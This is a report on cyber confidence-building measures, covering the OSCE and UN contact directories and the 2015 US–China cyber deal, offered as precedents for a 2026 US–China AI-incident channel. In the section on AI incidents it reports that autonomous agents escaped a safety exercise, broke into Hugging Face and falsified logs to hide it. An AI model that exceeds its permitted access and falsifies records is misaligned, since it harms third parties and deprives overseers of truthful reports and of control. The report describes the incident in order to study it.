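# Cyber Confidence-Building Measures and Computer Emergency Team Channels as Precedents for Sharing AI Incidents

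## What are cyber confidence-building measures, emergency response teams and AI incidents?

A cyber confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, by which states exchange information or keep in contact about computer attacks, to keep an intrusion that neither side fully understands from turning into a conflict. Since about 2013, governments have agreed lists of such measures, named officials whom other governments can reach, opened voice lines for emergencies and linked the technical teams that deal with break-ins. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a similar "communication channel" between the United States and China for AI incidents, according to *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, confirmed it a day later in *Urgent* (2026). Nobody yet knows how that channel will work in a crisis.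 The cyber arrangements are the closest precedent, though a patchy one. Pleil (2025), in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, a study of how governments have put such measures into practice, notes that agreements between two states are typically confidential.

### Where the idea comes from

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) date from the Cold War. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders to lower the risk that an accident, a miscalculation or a surprise attack would start a nuclear war. In 1975, 35 states, including these two, concluded the *Helsinki Final Act* at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). It was the first formal text to state the purpose of such measures, which was to reduce the danger of conflict through misunderstanding, particularly where states "lack clear and timely information" about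 each other's military activities. Large exercises could hide preparations for a surprise attack, so the states agreed to announce exercises of 25,000 troops or more in advance, according to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which grew out of the conference. CBMs are not legally binding, though a state that ignores one damages its reputation. They will not stop a government that wants a war, but Pleil claims that they can slow a slide into one that nobody intended.

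### Why cyber operations are hard to build confidence about

Announcing a military exercise works partly because troops are visible, so satellites or foreign observers may catch a state that understates their numbers. Pleil examines equivalent checks for computer attacks and finds each one weak. Inspectors cannot count malware, since anyone can copy it and send it round the world in seconds. They would also struggle to tell attack tools from defensive ones, because security teams and attackers can use the same program to scan a network for weak points. Budgets have the same problem, although spending on specialist staff might reveal a trend.

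A serious inspection would also need technical access to a state's own systems, which could expose vulnerabilities (flaws in software or hardware that an attacker can use). A state that keeps a stock of zero-days (vulnerabilities for which the maker has no fix yet) has a reason not to let a rival look. A standard inspection would also miss most signs of intruders who use a technique called living off the land. They bring no malware, but enter through a legitimate remote-access service and then use the administrative tools already on the machine. Intrusive checks are possible, since states let the International Atomic Energy Agency into their nuclear facilities, but cyber CBMs have so far had no verification mechanism and depend on what governments choose to reveal.

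Attribution means deciding who carried out an intrusion and whether a state ordered or tolerated it. Attackers rent servers in third countries, and Radicevic (2018) points out in *Promoting Cyber Stability between States* that even a prompt and correct identification of the attacker can leave the link to a government unproven. Some governments work through proxies, such as hired hackers, so they can deny involvement. Others run false-flag operations, in which one group imitates another. It may plant text in a foreign language, reuse the other group's code or invent an online persona to claim the attack. An outsider can even take over infrastructure that another attacker has built and operate from there, leaving investigators with good evidence that points to the wrong party.

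A victim that identifies the state responsible still has to work out what the intruder wanted. States enter each other's systems well before any open conflict to prepare for attack, and Pleil notes that this is hard to tell from espionage. An intruder in a power company's network can look the same whether it is collecting information or waiting for an order to switch the power off. Governments tend to treat spying as an irritation and preparation for attack as a threat, so a wrong guess matters. Asking the other state would help, but many states don't clear up their suspicions, either because they lack the technical means to be sure or because they have political reasons to stay silent.

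Pleil concedes in a footnote that no false-flag operation on record has led to escalation, so the danger is easy to overstate. Nobody can tell from this whether the channels helped, states were lucky, or governments tolerated more intrusion than their public statements imply. The case for cyber CBMs therefore rests more on a plausible risk than on a demonstrated one.

### Three kinds of channel

Radicevic describes a hypothetical incident in which a massive attack hits the energy infrastructure of State A, and A's technicians see an unusually large amount of traffic coming from State B. Officials in A will first assume that B launched the attack or paid someone to do it. But the attackers may only have routed their traffic through B's territory, without B's knowledge. If B has already told its neighbours something about its cyber policy and capabilities, officials in A can check whether the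 attack is consistent with them. They also need to talk to someone in B quickly, because confusion and mistaken blame are most likely in the first few hours. They could do this through any of three kinds of channel.

A **leaders' or security-council hotline** connects people who can commit their governments. The United States and Russia had a version for cyber incidents, a voice line that would let the US Cybersecurity Coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council manage a crisis directly.

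A **diplomatic point of contact** is a named office or person whom other states can reach about an incident. The OSCE (2020) describes how contacts are meant to get in touch at once, then request information or help over the organisation's own network using message templates. Organisers can run a communication check, a test message to see who answers and how fast. A state can also use its contacts to ask for a consultation, meaning talks with another state about an incident it suspects that state of causing, or one it fears may lead to tension. The United States and Russia had another government-to-government channel, their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already exchanged notices about nuclear weapons.

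A **technical link** joins computer emergency response teams. A computer emergency response team (CERT, also called a CSIRT) receives reports of computer incidents and coordinates the response, and most states have a national one. Its staff work with log files and infected machines. Many teams know each other through professional networks such as the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), regardless of relations between their governments. The US–Russian arrangement included a CERT link, so on paper the two countries had all three kinds of channel at once.

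These categories overlap in practice. The OSCE's directory, for instance, includes both policy officials and technicians. The distinction still matters because a diplomat and an engineer will respond differently to the same message.

### Four kinds of content

State A could send four rather different things to State B.

It could send an incident notification, a message that a specific incident has happened or is under way. In Radicevic's example, the sender might write a few lines to report that its grid is under attack and that some of the traffic comes from the recipient's territory. The sender doesn't have to blame anybody.

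It could send indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as an internet address or the fingerprint of a malicious file. B's technicians can then search their own networks for these traces.

Vulnerability details describe the flaw that let the attacker in. A recipient can use them to repair the flaw or to exploit it before others have repaired it, and the sender cannot control which.

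The last kind of message is an accusation by one side or a denial by the other, and it concerns who is responsible. B's engineers can check whether a suspicious address exists on their network, but an accusation depends on attribution, which the accused government can always dispute.

States may send any of these through any channel. The table is a rough judgement of which of them suit each channel, based on who communicates through it.

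| Channel | Notification | Technical indicators | Vulnerability details | Accusation or denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' or security-council hotline | For the gravest incidents | Too detailed | Too detailed | Good fit: the speakers carry authority |
| Diplomatic point of contact | Good fit | Possible, for passing on to technicians | Poor fit | Good fit, discreetly, through a consultation |
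| Link between CERTs | Good fit, as routine business | Good fit | Possible, where the teams trust each other | Poor fit: technicians do not speak for the state |

A state may have a working channel for one kind of information but none for the kind it needs in a crisis. For example, two CERTs can exchange addresses every week while their governments have no agreed way to ask each other about intent. Pleil describes OSCE consultations as a way to fill that gap, since a state that suspects another can use them to ask for clarification, request that harmful activity stop or seek help without making a public accusation.

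### The organisations involved

The OSCE is the largest regional security organisation, with 57 participating states across Europe, North America and Central Asia. They include the United States, Russia and Ukraine, but not China. The participating states have agreed 16 cyber confidence-building measures.

China does take part at the United Nations, which has dealt with the subject in two kinds of group. The Group of Governmental Experts (the "UN expert group") began with a Russian proposal in 2003. It brought together experts from a limited number of states, always including the five permanent members of the Security Council, to write reports by consensus. It first succeeded in 2010, and did so again in 2013 and 2015. The 2013 report recommended applying existing international law to cyberspace and said that voluntary CBMs could reduce the risk of conflict. In 2017 the 25 members failed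 to agree on a new report, although their chair said they still agreed on CBMs and on defining protocols for incident notification. The last expert group agreed on a report in May 2021.

The open-ended working groups of 2019 to 2021 and 2021 to 2025 were open to every UN member. The UN has had its own list of cyber CBMs since 2023. Broadly, the UN groups recommended measures and the regional organisations worked out the details, though each influenced the other. According to Radicevic, the expert group's reports shaped the debate in the OSCE, and the OSCE's experience informed later reports.

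### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the US broadcaster Voice of America, describes an example of unexpected behaviour. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. The break-in was an accident in that OpenAI had meant the agents to stay inside the test.

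In a misuse case, a person directs the system to do harm. A criminal gang might set an AI agent to break into a hospital's network and lock its records until someone pays. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made an accusation of misuse on a larger scale, claiming that "dangerous" Chinese AI models are being used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

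A victim may be unable to tell an accident from misuse by examining its own network, because both leave an intrusion and perhaps some altered logs. Investigators of an ordinary cyberattack ask who ordered it, but when an autonomous agent carried out the intrusion, they must first ask whether anyone ordered it.

The three experts VOA interviewed about the US–China channel disagreed on which events should count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for notification would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected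 behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The Hugging Face break-in easily meets Triolo's test, but whether it meets Chan's depends on how one values the damage. Triolo added that the two governments would still have to agree on a threshold.

The United States and China use different names for the subject. The White House calls the talks that accompany the channel a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, while Xinhua's announcement refers to artificial intelligence throughout. Cyber diplomats had similar trouble. Radicevic lists divergent terms and definitions among the early obstacles at the UN, and the first OSCE measures asked states to provide lists of their terminology.

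### Timeline, 2012–2026

- **April 2012:** The OSCE sets up a working group to draft cyber CBMs.
- **June 2013:** The UN expert group recommends applying existing international law to cyberspace.
- **December 2013:** The OSCE states adopt their first eleven cyber CBMs.
- **July 2015:** The UN expert group recommends CBMs of its own for all member states.
- **2015:** The United States and China reach an agreement on cybercrime and cyber espionage.
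- **March 2016:** The OSCE states add five measures, which makes sixteen.
- **2017:** The UN expert group fails to agree on a new report.
- **2019:** The first UN open-ended working group on cyber security begins work.
- **2021:** A second working group takes over and sits until 2025.
- **2023:** The UN adopts a list of cyber CBMs.
- **July 2026:** Agents built with OpenAI models break into Hugging Face during a safety exercise.
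- **25–26 September 2026:** The United States and China announce a channel for AI incidents.
- **20 November 2026:** Bessent says that Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen, agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

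## What did the OSCE states agree, and have they used it?

In their sixteen cyber measures, the OSCE states promised to name people whom the others can call. Nearly all have done so, and the organisation tests those contacts twice a year. But according to Pleil, no state has yet used the measure for the hardest case, asking for talks with another member it suspects of an attack.

### The decisions of 2013 and 2016

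The OSCE's Permanent Council, where member states take decisions, adopted the first eleven measures as Decision No. 1106 in Kyiv on 3 December 2013, with Ukraine in the chair. According to the council's journal, *Special Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2013), the session lasted ten minutes. The difficult negotiations had already taken place in the working group of 2012. Russia joined the consensus but attached an interpretative statement explaining how it understood the text.

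OSCE states adopted five more cyber measures on 10 March 2016, in Decision No. 1202, two years after Russia annexed Crimea. The OSCE's journal of that session, *1092nd Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2016), shows that the measures were the first item of the day and that the EU thanked the United States for chairing the working group. Three items later, Ukraine accused Russia of "ongoing aggression", and Russia raised the need to implement the Minsk agreements, the ceasefire deals for eastern Ukraine. The Russian delegation said the cyber decision confirmed that states could reach consensus "regardless of the political situation".

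The OSCE states reached agreement partly by asking little of each other. Russia's delegation particularly praised the measures for being voluntary, and the Russian Foreign Ministry (2016) listed this among the main elements of Russia's own approach. The American delegation welcomed the measures for a different reason. It described modern cyberattacks as "virtually untraceable" and hoped that regular exchanges would remove some of the mistrust this causes.

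The OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security* describes all sixteen measures as non-binding, but adds that all 57 states have made a political commitment to them. Nearly every measure includes the word "voluntary" or "voluntarily", and one only encourages states to have suitable laws. Three main promises lack that qualifier. States will use the OSCE as a forum, each name a contact point, and have their experts meet at least three times a year. In a review published after ten years, the OSCE counted only the contact points and the meetings as continuously implemented. Both take little effort, and anyone can check whether a state has complied.

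The table lists the measures in short form, with Pleil's rating of how far states had put each one into practice by late 2025.

| No. | What the states said they would do | Pleil's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Share their views on threats | Not widely implemented |
| 2 | Help their national bodies cooperate and exchange information | Too little data |
| 3 | Hold consultations to reduce misperception and tension | Widely implemented |
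| 4 | Share what they do to keep the internet open and secure | Not widely implemented |
| 5 | Use the OSCE as a forum for dialogue and good practice | Widely implemented |
| 6 | Have laws that allow fast cooperation against crime and terrorism | Widely implemented |
| 7 | Share their strategies, policies and organisation | Widely implemented |
| 8 | Name points of contact and keep the details current | Widely implemented |
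| 9 | Share lists of national terms, later a common glossary | Lists widely implemented, common definitions dropped |
| 10 | Exchange views over OSCE platforms, including its Communications Network | Widely implemented |
| 11 | Send experts to meet at least three times a year | Widely implemented |
| 12 | Hold workshops and regional exchanges | Not widely implemented |
| 13 | Train officials in protected channels and clarify how to handle requests | Widely implemented |
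| 14 | Promote partnerships with companies | Widely implemented, much of it implicitly |
| 15 | Cooperate on critical infrastructure, for instance by grading incidents | Widely implemented, much of it implicitly |
| 16 | Encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities | Not widely implemented |

Measures 1 to 11 date from 2013 and the rest from 2016. Most of them concern periods without a crisis. Pleil treats measures 3, 8, 10 and 13 as a single crisis mechanism and thinks each would be of limited use without the others. Measures 15 and 16 also matter once something has gone wrong.

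### One incident, step by step

Suppose that late on a Friday malware wipes the computers that run the cranes at a container port in State A. State A's national CERT finds that the malware was controlled from a server in State B. Both states are OSCE members, and they are on bad terms.

A's technicians first have to decide how serious the incident is. CBM 15 encourages states to adopt a scale that grades incidents by size and seriousness, and 35 of the 57 states have such a scale or are developing one. On A's scale, a stopped port ranks high enough for the CERT to alert the foreign ministry. If B's officials know how A's scale works, the grade also shows them that this is not a routine complaint. In a state without a scale, the judgement depends heavily on who is on duty.

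A then looks up B in the directory of contacts that the OSCE keeps under CBM 8 and makes two calls. Its engineers ask B's engineers to examine the server. Its diplomat tells B's diplomat about the request and adds that A has not reached a conclusion yet. CBM 8 gives states thirty days to report a change in their contact details, but it sets no deadline for B to respond.

Next, A puts its request in writing and sends it over the OSCE's Communications Network (CBM 10), a computer system that links the capitals. The network already existed when the states agreed the cyber measures. In 2013 they undertook to explore using it for cyber matters, but they did not approve this until 2017. The message follows one of nine templates that states have drawn up to put CBM 13 into practice, including forms for reporting an incident, asking for information, expressing concern and seeking a consultation.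 A form helps even a tired official write to an unfriendly government without accidentally sounding accusatory, and it shows the recipient at a glance what A wants. If B has not joined the network, A has to use the telephone and e-mail.

B might find that criminals had rented the server, then switch it off and send A the logs, which would probably settle the matter. If A is willing to share the information, it could then tell B and others which flaw the malware had used and how to fix it, as CBM 16 encourages. But B might also reply that it found nothing unusual, or not reply at all.

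A can now ask for a consultation under CBM 3. Germany and Switzerland took on working out the procedure, since the OSCE's older crisis procedures were designed for military activities and do not suit computer attacks well. A's officials raise their suspicion with B's officials in private, at whatever level the two sides think appropriate, and hear B's account, which may confirm or weaken the suspicion. A does not have to publish its evidence, which might reveal how it traced the server or where its own defences are weak. B can refuse to talk, because consultations are voluntary too. None of the sixteen measures provides for an outside investigator or a ruling on who was responsible. If B denies everything, A has to rely on its own judgement and whatever little it learned from how B denied it.

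### Who has joined, and who answers

Naming a contact is about the easiest commitment on the list, but in 2015, two years after agreeing to it, only around 60% of the states had done so. By 2023, 56 of the 57 states had named a contact, and one state was still missing in Pleil's 2025 study.

Pleil attributes the rise to patient work by the OSCE's secretariat, which arranged study tours, visits between national teams (including teams from states that are not political friends) and, from 2019, an annual conference. The OSCE reports that 86 contacts from 51 states attended the June 2024 conference in Vienna. The organisation's cyber security officer, Szilvia Tóth, called the network a "living community" and more than a phonebook. The OSCE is more guarded in *Strengthening the Work of the Confidence-Building Measure 8 Point of Contact*, which describes a project that runs until the end of 2026.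 It sees "significant untapped potential" in the network and still lists turning a directory into an active community as an aim.

The decisions provided no money for this work. In the closing provisions of Decision 1202, the OSCE (2016) offered states help with the measures on request and "within available resources". The Netherlands and the United States paid for the Vienna meeting. The network could therefore decline if a few donors lost interest, even if no state renounced any of the measures.

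Since 2016 the secretariat has run communication checks twice a year. In the simplest version, contacts must confirm within 24 hours that their directory details are correct. In a harder version, the secretariat sends contacts an invented cross-border incident to deal with within 48 hours, using the templates and sometimes working with their counterparts in other states. The secretariat then reports to the states, without naming anyone, how many took part and how quickly they responded. Pleil describes the response rate as good overall but gives no figure.

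These tests are lenient. A contact who answers after 23 hours passes, but would be of little help in a crisis if confusion and mistaken blame are most likely in the first few hours, as Radicevic argued. The checks do confirm that the address works and that somebody reads the messages, so a government can learn before an attack, rather than during one, that its contact in a neighbouring country has retired.

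It is much harder to say how often states have used the directory for real incidents, because the secretariat does not track this. Pleil found three cases that governments had made public. Kazakhstan asked another state for information during a cyber incident. The Czech Republic warned the other members about attacks on hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. Germany has used the network since May 2022 to share information on major incidents, including the 2023 attack on Südwestfalen-IT, which provides computer services to local authorities in western Germany.

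There may be more cases, since governments have little reason to publicize such messages. The published ones come from the Czech Republic and Germany, which described them in papers for the UN working group. Both belong to an informal group of states there that promotes CBMs, so they are unlikely to have picked embarrassing examples. Each message was a warning or a request for information, and no published account describes a state confronting another that it suspects. Of the four kinds of content described earlier, the network has a short record of carrying notifications and no public record of carrying accusations or denials.

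### Why an unused measure counts as "widely implemented"

Pleil rates CBM 3, the consultations, as widely implemented, although she reports that no state has applied it to a real case. Under her definition, a measure is widely implemented if a large majority of states actively carry it out and/or take part in activities meant to put it into practice. The consultations meet this definition through exercises. In 2024 the states used the consultation procedure, along with other measures, in a tabletop exercise, and in 2025 they repeated the exercise with the actual contacts, the Communications Network and the templates.

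The "widely implemented" rating is defensible if it describes readiness. Most people would say that a lifeboat with a regularly trained crew is in service, even if it has never been called out. But readers who see only the rating will probably assume that states consult each other, which they have not done through this procedure.

CBM 6 encourages states to have laws that let their police and other authorities cooperate quickly against cybercrime. Pleil also rates it as widely implemented, chiefly because 85% of OSCE states have signed or ratified the Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime. That treaty entered into force in 2004, nine years before the OSCE adopted its first cyber measure, and Pleil acknowledges that states did not pass such laws for the sake of the CBM. She calls this implicit implementation and counts it because leaving it out would give too bleak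 a picture of the conditions in which the measures operate. The same rating therefore covers laws that would exist anyway, drills, and the contact network, which states have used at least occasionally.

The OSCE's own statistic is even weaker evidence. Its ten-year review reported that the share of states implementing at least one of the sixteen measures rose from 61% in 2015 to 90% in 2016 and 98% in 2022. The 2015 and 2022 figures almost exactly match the share of states that had named a contact at those times, and Pleil suspects that most states were counted for this measure. So the 98% may show little more than that 56 governments have named a contact.

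Pleil concedes that nobody can calculate how many cyber operations the measures deterred or calmed down, because crises that never happened leave no record. If a crisis did die down, the governments involved would probably keep the reason to themselves. This limits what any study could find, but better metrics than the present ones are still possible. The secretariat could ask each state once a year how many messages it had sent to contacts and how many had been answered within a day, without asking what the messages said. It could also publish the average response time in the checks. These numbers would at least show whether anyone is using the network between drills, though they would not prove that it prevents conflict.

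### The network after Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Both are OSCE states and had agreed to all sixteen measures. A few weeks later, the Danish delegate told the UN working group that Russia's attack, including its malicious cyber operations, ran directly counter to confidence-building. Since the invasion, other parts of the OSCE's work have been blocked.

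The states' cyber experts continued to meet, usually four times a year, which is more often than they had promised. Contacts from 51 states came to Vienna in 2024, the third year of the war. Pleil writes that "all participating States" engaged constructively in that year's consultation exercise. The OSCE uses that phrase for its 57 members, so taken literally it includes Russia and Ukraine, though she may have meant only the states that took part. Germany has become a more active user, and gave the tension in the region as its reason.

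One can argue from this that the measures failed. The OSCE states adopted CBM 3 for cases where one of them suspects another of an attack, and there have been many. The best example came in 2017, before the full invasion, when attackers slipped malware called NotPetya into an update of a Ukrainian tax program. It looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data, and it spread on its own to around 49,000 systems in 65 countries, causing damage estimated at more than ten billion dollars. The United States and others later attributed it to Russian military intelligence. The case was very well suited to a consultation because several OSCE members suffered damage, the motive was unclear at first, and the suspect sat in the same working group. CBM 3 had been in place for more than three years. According to Pleil, no state invoked it then or has invoked it during the war.

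Part of the explanation is that the states had promised to consult but had not settled how to ask for a consultation. Germany and Switzerland only took up that question after 2018, when the OSCE began inviting states to "adopt" a measure and develop it, and the finished procedure is still new. I would not give this explanation much weight, since governments that want to talk rarely wait for a formal procedure.

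The other reading, Pleil's own, is that keeping the channels open in tense times may matter more than any breakthrough in carrying out a particular measure. By that standard the network has done well. Its directory stayed intact and its checks kept running through the worst rupture in the OSCE's history. When two governments decide to talk, they will already know who is in charge on the other side, and the people involved may even have met.

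Much of this is true of the contacts and less so of the consultations. Staying in a directory takes a government almost no effort, so Russia's continued membership is little evidence that Moscow would answer a serious question from Kyiv or Washington. Russia was not the sender in any of the three uses that Pleil lists. Germany's increased use consists of sharing information about attacks, which is valuable but much easier than asking a rival whether it was behind them. The contact network has continued through a war between two of its members. But after more than a decade, its ability to help them, or any other pair of adversaries, clear up a suspicion is still untested, and the occasions that passed without a consultation count against it.

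### The UN's global directory

China is not in the OSCE, so the network does not connect Washington and Beijing. The United Nations has a directory that every member state can join. The idea dates to the expert group's 2013 report, but states agreed to set up the directory only in 2022, and it opened in May 2024.

By then 92 states had named contacts. By mid-2025 about 120 had done so, a little over 60% of the UN's 193 members, and the list had roughly 300 people on it. The OSCE had reached about the same share of its own members in 2015, two years after its states agreed to name contacts.

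The UN also runs its tests twice a year. Its disarmament office sends a message to every contact, who has 48 hours to confirm receipt. In June and December 2024, between 60 and 70% did. If that rate also holds for states, roughly 30 to 45% of UN members answered a test message in 2024. In March 2025 the chair of the working group also held a first online exercise, in which contacts practised using the directory across different time zones. The OSCE has to deal with time differences too, with members from Vancouver to Vladivostok, but any link between Washington and Beijing would face them every day.

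In a real incident, an official calls or e-mails the other state's contact, gives a name and affiliation, describes the incident in as much detail as possible, asks for information and proposes a channel for further conversation. The contact should answer at once or, failing that, say when an answer will come. This expectation goes slightly further than the OSCE's CBM 8, which does not mention response times, although here too the caller has no remedy if the estimate never arrives.

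In other respects the UN directory offers less. It has no counterpart to the Communications Network. The website lists contact details, but two states that want to exchange anything sensitive have to agree on their own channel, possibly in the middle of the incident. Standard message templates were still under discussion in 2025. The UN secretariat had made a proposal, and states had referred the question to the permanent body that succeeds the working group. Pleil also notes that states have not fully agreed on the directory's purpose. Some want to use it for training and sharing knowledge as well as for emergencies, and delegates have already discussed how a state might misuse it.

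## Did the 2015 US–China cyber agreement work?

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced a cyber agreement that included a hotline. Break-ins by Chinese groups at foreign companies fell sharply around that time, but the decline had begun more than a year earlier. By 2018, US officials were accusing China of violating the agreement. The hotline opened in 2016, and neither government appears to have published an account of any calls.

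### The four promises

The White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) contains the text of the agreement. The two governments agreed to give timely answers to each other's requests for information or help with malicious cyber activity, but the text sets no deadline. Each would also help to investigate cybercrimes, collect electronic evidence and stop attacks coming from its own territory, as far as its national laws allowed.

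In the agreement's best-known promise, each government said it would not "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer, including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". This wording is narrow enough that a government could steal a turbine design for its navy without breaking the promise. Nor would it break the promise if its freelance hackers sold designs to a factory without its knowledge.

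The two sides also agreed to work with other countries on norms, meaning voluntary rules for how states behave online. They welcomed the UN expert group's July 2015 report and planned to form a group of senior experts to continue the discussion. The senior experts first met in May 2016.

Finally, they set up a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue. The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security would lead the US side, and an official of ministerial rank would lead the Chinese side. They would review how quickly and how well each side had answered the other's requests, and a hotline would handle problems that arose with those requests. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch*, the American co-chairs described the hotline as meant for urgent issues or difficulties that the two sides had not otherwise resolved.

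Suppose the FBI traces stolen bank data to a server in Shanghai. It asks China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, to secure the server's logs, and nobody replies. An American official can use the hotline to press for a reply, and if that fails, the ministers can raise the request at their next meeting. So the hotline was mainly for chasing late replies, and was much narrower in purpose than the US–Russian crisis line.

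The agreement's mechanisms could not show whether China was keeping its promise on theft, because the ministers were to review answers to requests and had no power to inspect anything. According to the White House's *Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, Joint Press Conference, September 25, 2015* (2015), Obama told reporters that the question now was "are words followed by actions". To find out, Washington had to rely on its own intelligence and private security firms.

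### The spying it left alone

The agreement does not restrict espionage for national security, which the United States regarded as legitimate and practised itself. Earlier in 2015, the US government had learned that hackers had taken data on 22 million people from its personnel agency, the Office of Personnel Management. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* that China was suspected, but US officials were careful to treat the theft as ordinary spying. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said he "kind of" saluted the hackers.

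American officials had long tried to get Beijing to accept that spying for a government differs from stealing for a company. According to *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a briefing for Congress by Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015), the pledge seemed to signal that China accepted this distinction for the first time. The briefing also noted observers' concern that the agreement might not reflect the intentions of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

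At the press conference, Xi said through an interpreter that neither government would engage in "online theft of intellectual properties", without the qualifier about competitive advantage. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) does include that qualifier. In a passage on technology trade, it adds that states and companies should not use technology and commercial advantages "by illegal methods" for commercial gain. Chinese officials could quote that sentence against American technology companies as easily as American officials could quote the pledge against China.

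### The threat of sanctions

After the United States indicted five PLA officers for hacking in May 2014, Beijing suspended official cyber talks. On 1 April 2015 Obama signed an executive order that let the Treasury freeze the US property of anyone responsible for serious malicious cyber activity, including the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain, and barred such people from the country. By the end of August, newspapers were reporting that the administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September, days before Xi arrived for the summit, Obama told American business leaders that he was preparing measures to show the Chinese "this is not just a matter of us being mildly upset".

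Segal thought the threat seemed to have worked, though he asked whether Beijing had changed its mind or only wanted to save a summit that mattered to Xi at home. According to press reports, Chinese police arrested a handful of hackers at Washington's request before the visit. China did not publicize the arrests and the US government did not confirm them. Outside experts with contacts among Chinese hackers suggested that the men had supplied malware to the army without belonging to it. By mid-October the Treasury had not used the order against anyone, but Obama had kept the option open. The agreement's effect is difficult to separate from the threat's, since China made its promise while the threat was still in force.

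### Did the break-ins fall?

Early reports conflicted. Within three weeks of the agreement, security companies had reported new attacks on pharmaceutical firms. *China and the U.S. are an Unlikely Duo to Combat Cybercrime* (Hackett, 2015) described a report by the security firm CrowdStrike that linked intrusions at several US companies to Chinese hackers. Anonymous officials told the *Washington Post* that they had seen a reduction, but the head of US counterintelligence, Bill Evanina, said he had no indication from the private sector "that anything has changed".

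The most detailed public count came out the following June in *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It covers activity from early 2013 to mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. The company drew on its investigations of break-ins, the client networks it monitored and data from its security products. It counted a compromise whenever an intruder got into a victim's network from outside. FireEye found 262 compromises, 182 in the United States and 80 across 25 other countries and territories.

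According to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), the number of active compromises in FireEye's monthly chart fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. A FireEye analyst told FCW that 13 groups had broken into corporate networks in the United States, Europe or Japan since September 2015, compared with the 60 to 70 Chinese groups the company had tracked in 2013.

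The monthly numbers presumably count every compromise still active that month, so an intruder who stayed for a year appears twelve times. If they counted only new break-ins, four months at the April 2014 level would exceed the total of 262 for the whole period. The monthly numbers could therefore have fallen because companies removed intruders faster, even if the number of new attempts stayed the same.

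The blog emptywheel also pointed out that the recent figures might rise as companies called FireEye in for attacks that had started months or years before. An intrusion that began in April 2016 but was discovered in 2017 would be missing from the chart, making the last few months look quieter than they were. Late discovery is much less likely to explain a fall already under way in 2014. The blog also complained that FireEye had not broken down the decline, for example by industry.

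FireEye had little commercial reason to invent a decline in Chinese hacking. It soon cut jobs and lowered its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, according to International Business Times' *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*. The company told investors that each incident now took less time and work to respond to because the attacks had changed. But after a poor quarter, it also had a reason to blame its market.

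Government officials supported the finding. John Carlin, an assistant attorney general, confirmed in 2016 that attacks had become fewer but more focused. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), accused China of violating the agreement but said the number of attacks had dropped dramatically, according to Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*. The NSA can observe Chinese operations without relying on FireEye's customers, so the drop in volume was probably real.

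It is less certain whether the theft that the agreement banned had dropped. FireEye continued to find groups inside commercial networks after September 2015. Three of them got into four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, though FireEye saw no data leave. Another spent the months up to March 2016 inside an American technology company, packing up files on navigation software that could help a missile designer or a manufacturer of car equipment. The agreement banned only theft for commercial advantage, and FireEye conceded that it could not tell whether the purpose was military or commercial without knowing who ended up using the data.

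### Why they fell

FireEye dated the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye also saw a further dip just before Xi's visit, and suspected that someone may have arranged it to avoid embarrassment at the summit. The agreement cannot have caused these earlier declines. It may have kept the numbers low afterwards, but nobody can tell how high they would have been without it.

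American pressure fits the timing of the decline better. The count was more than 70 in April 2014, the US indicted the PLA officers in May, and the decline began within weeks or months. The sanctions threat came too late to start the decline, though it fits the dip before the summit. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told Reuters that several causes, including the threat, "all contributed to a positive result", according to NDTV's *Chinese economic cyber espionage plummets in the US*. Pressure may also have changed who did the hacking. Unnamed officials told the *Washington Post* that the indictment had pushed much of the activity from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

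Xi was also reorganising China's hackers for reasons of his own. In February 2014 he took charge of a new leading group on internet security. His anti-corruption campaign punished officials who used state resources for private ends, which would include army hackers who moonlighted for companies. At the end of 2015 he combined military cyber operations under a new Strategic Support Force. This could explain why break-ins also fell in countries to which China had promised nothing. But FireEye did not publish monthly figures by country, so outsiders cannot check whether break-ins fell faster in the United States than elsewhere. The reorganisation and the agreement may also have helped each other. According to China-US Focus' *The China-US Cyber Spying Deal* (2016), Xi reportedly used the agreement to push reform and root out corruption in the army and the intelligence services.

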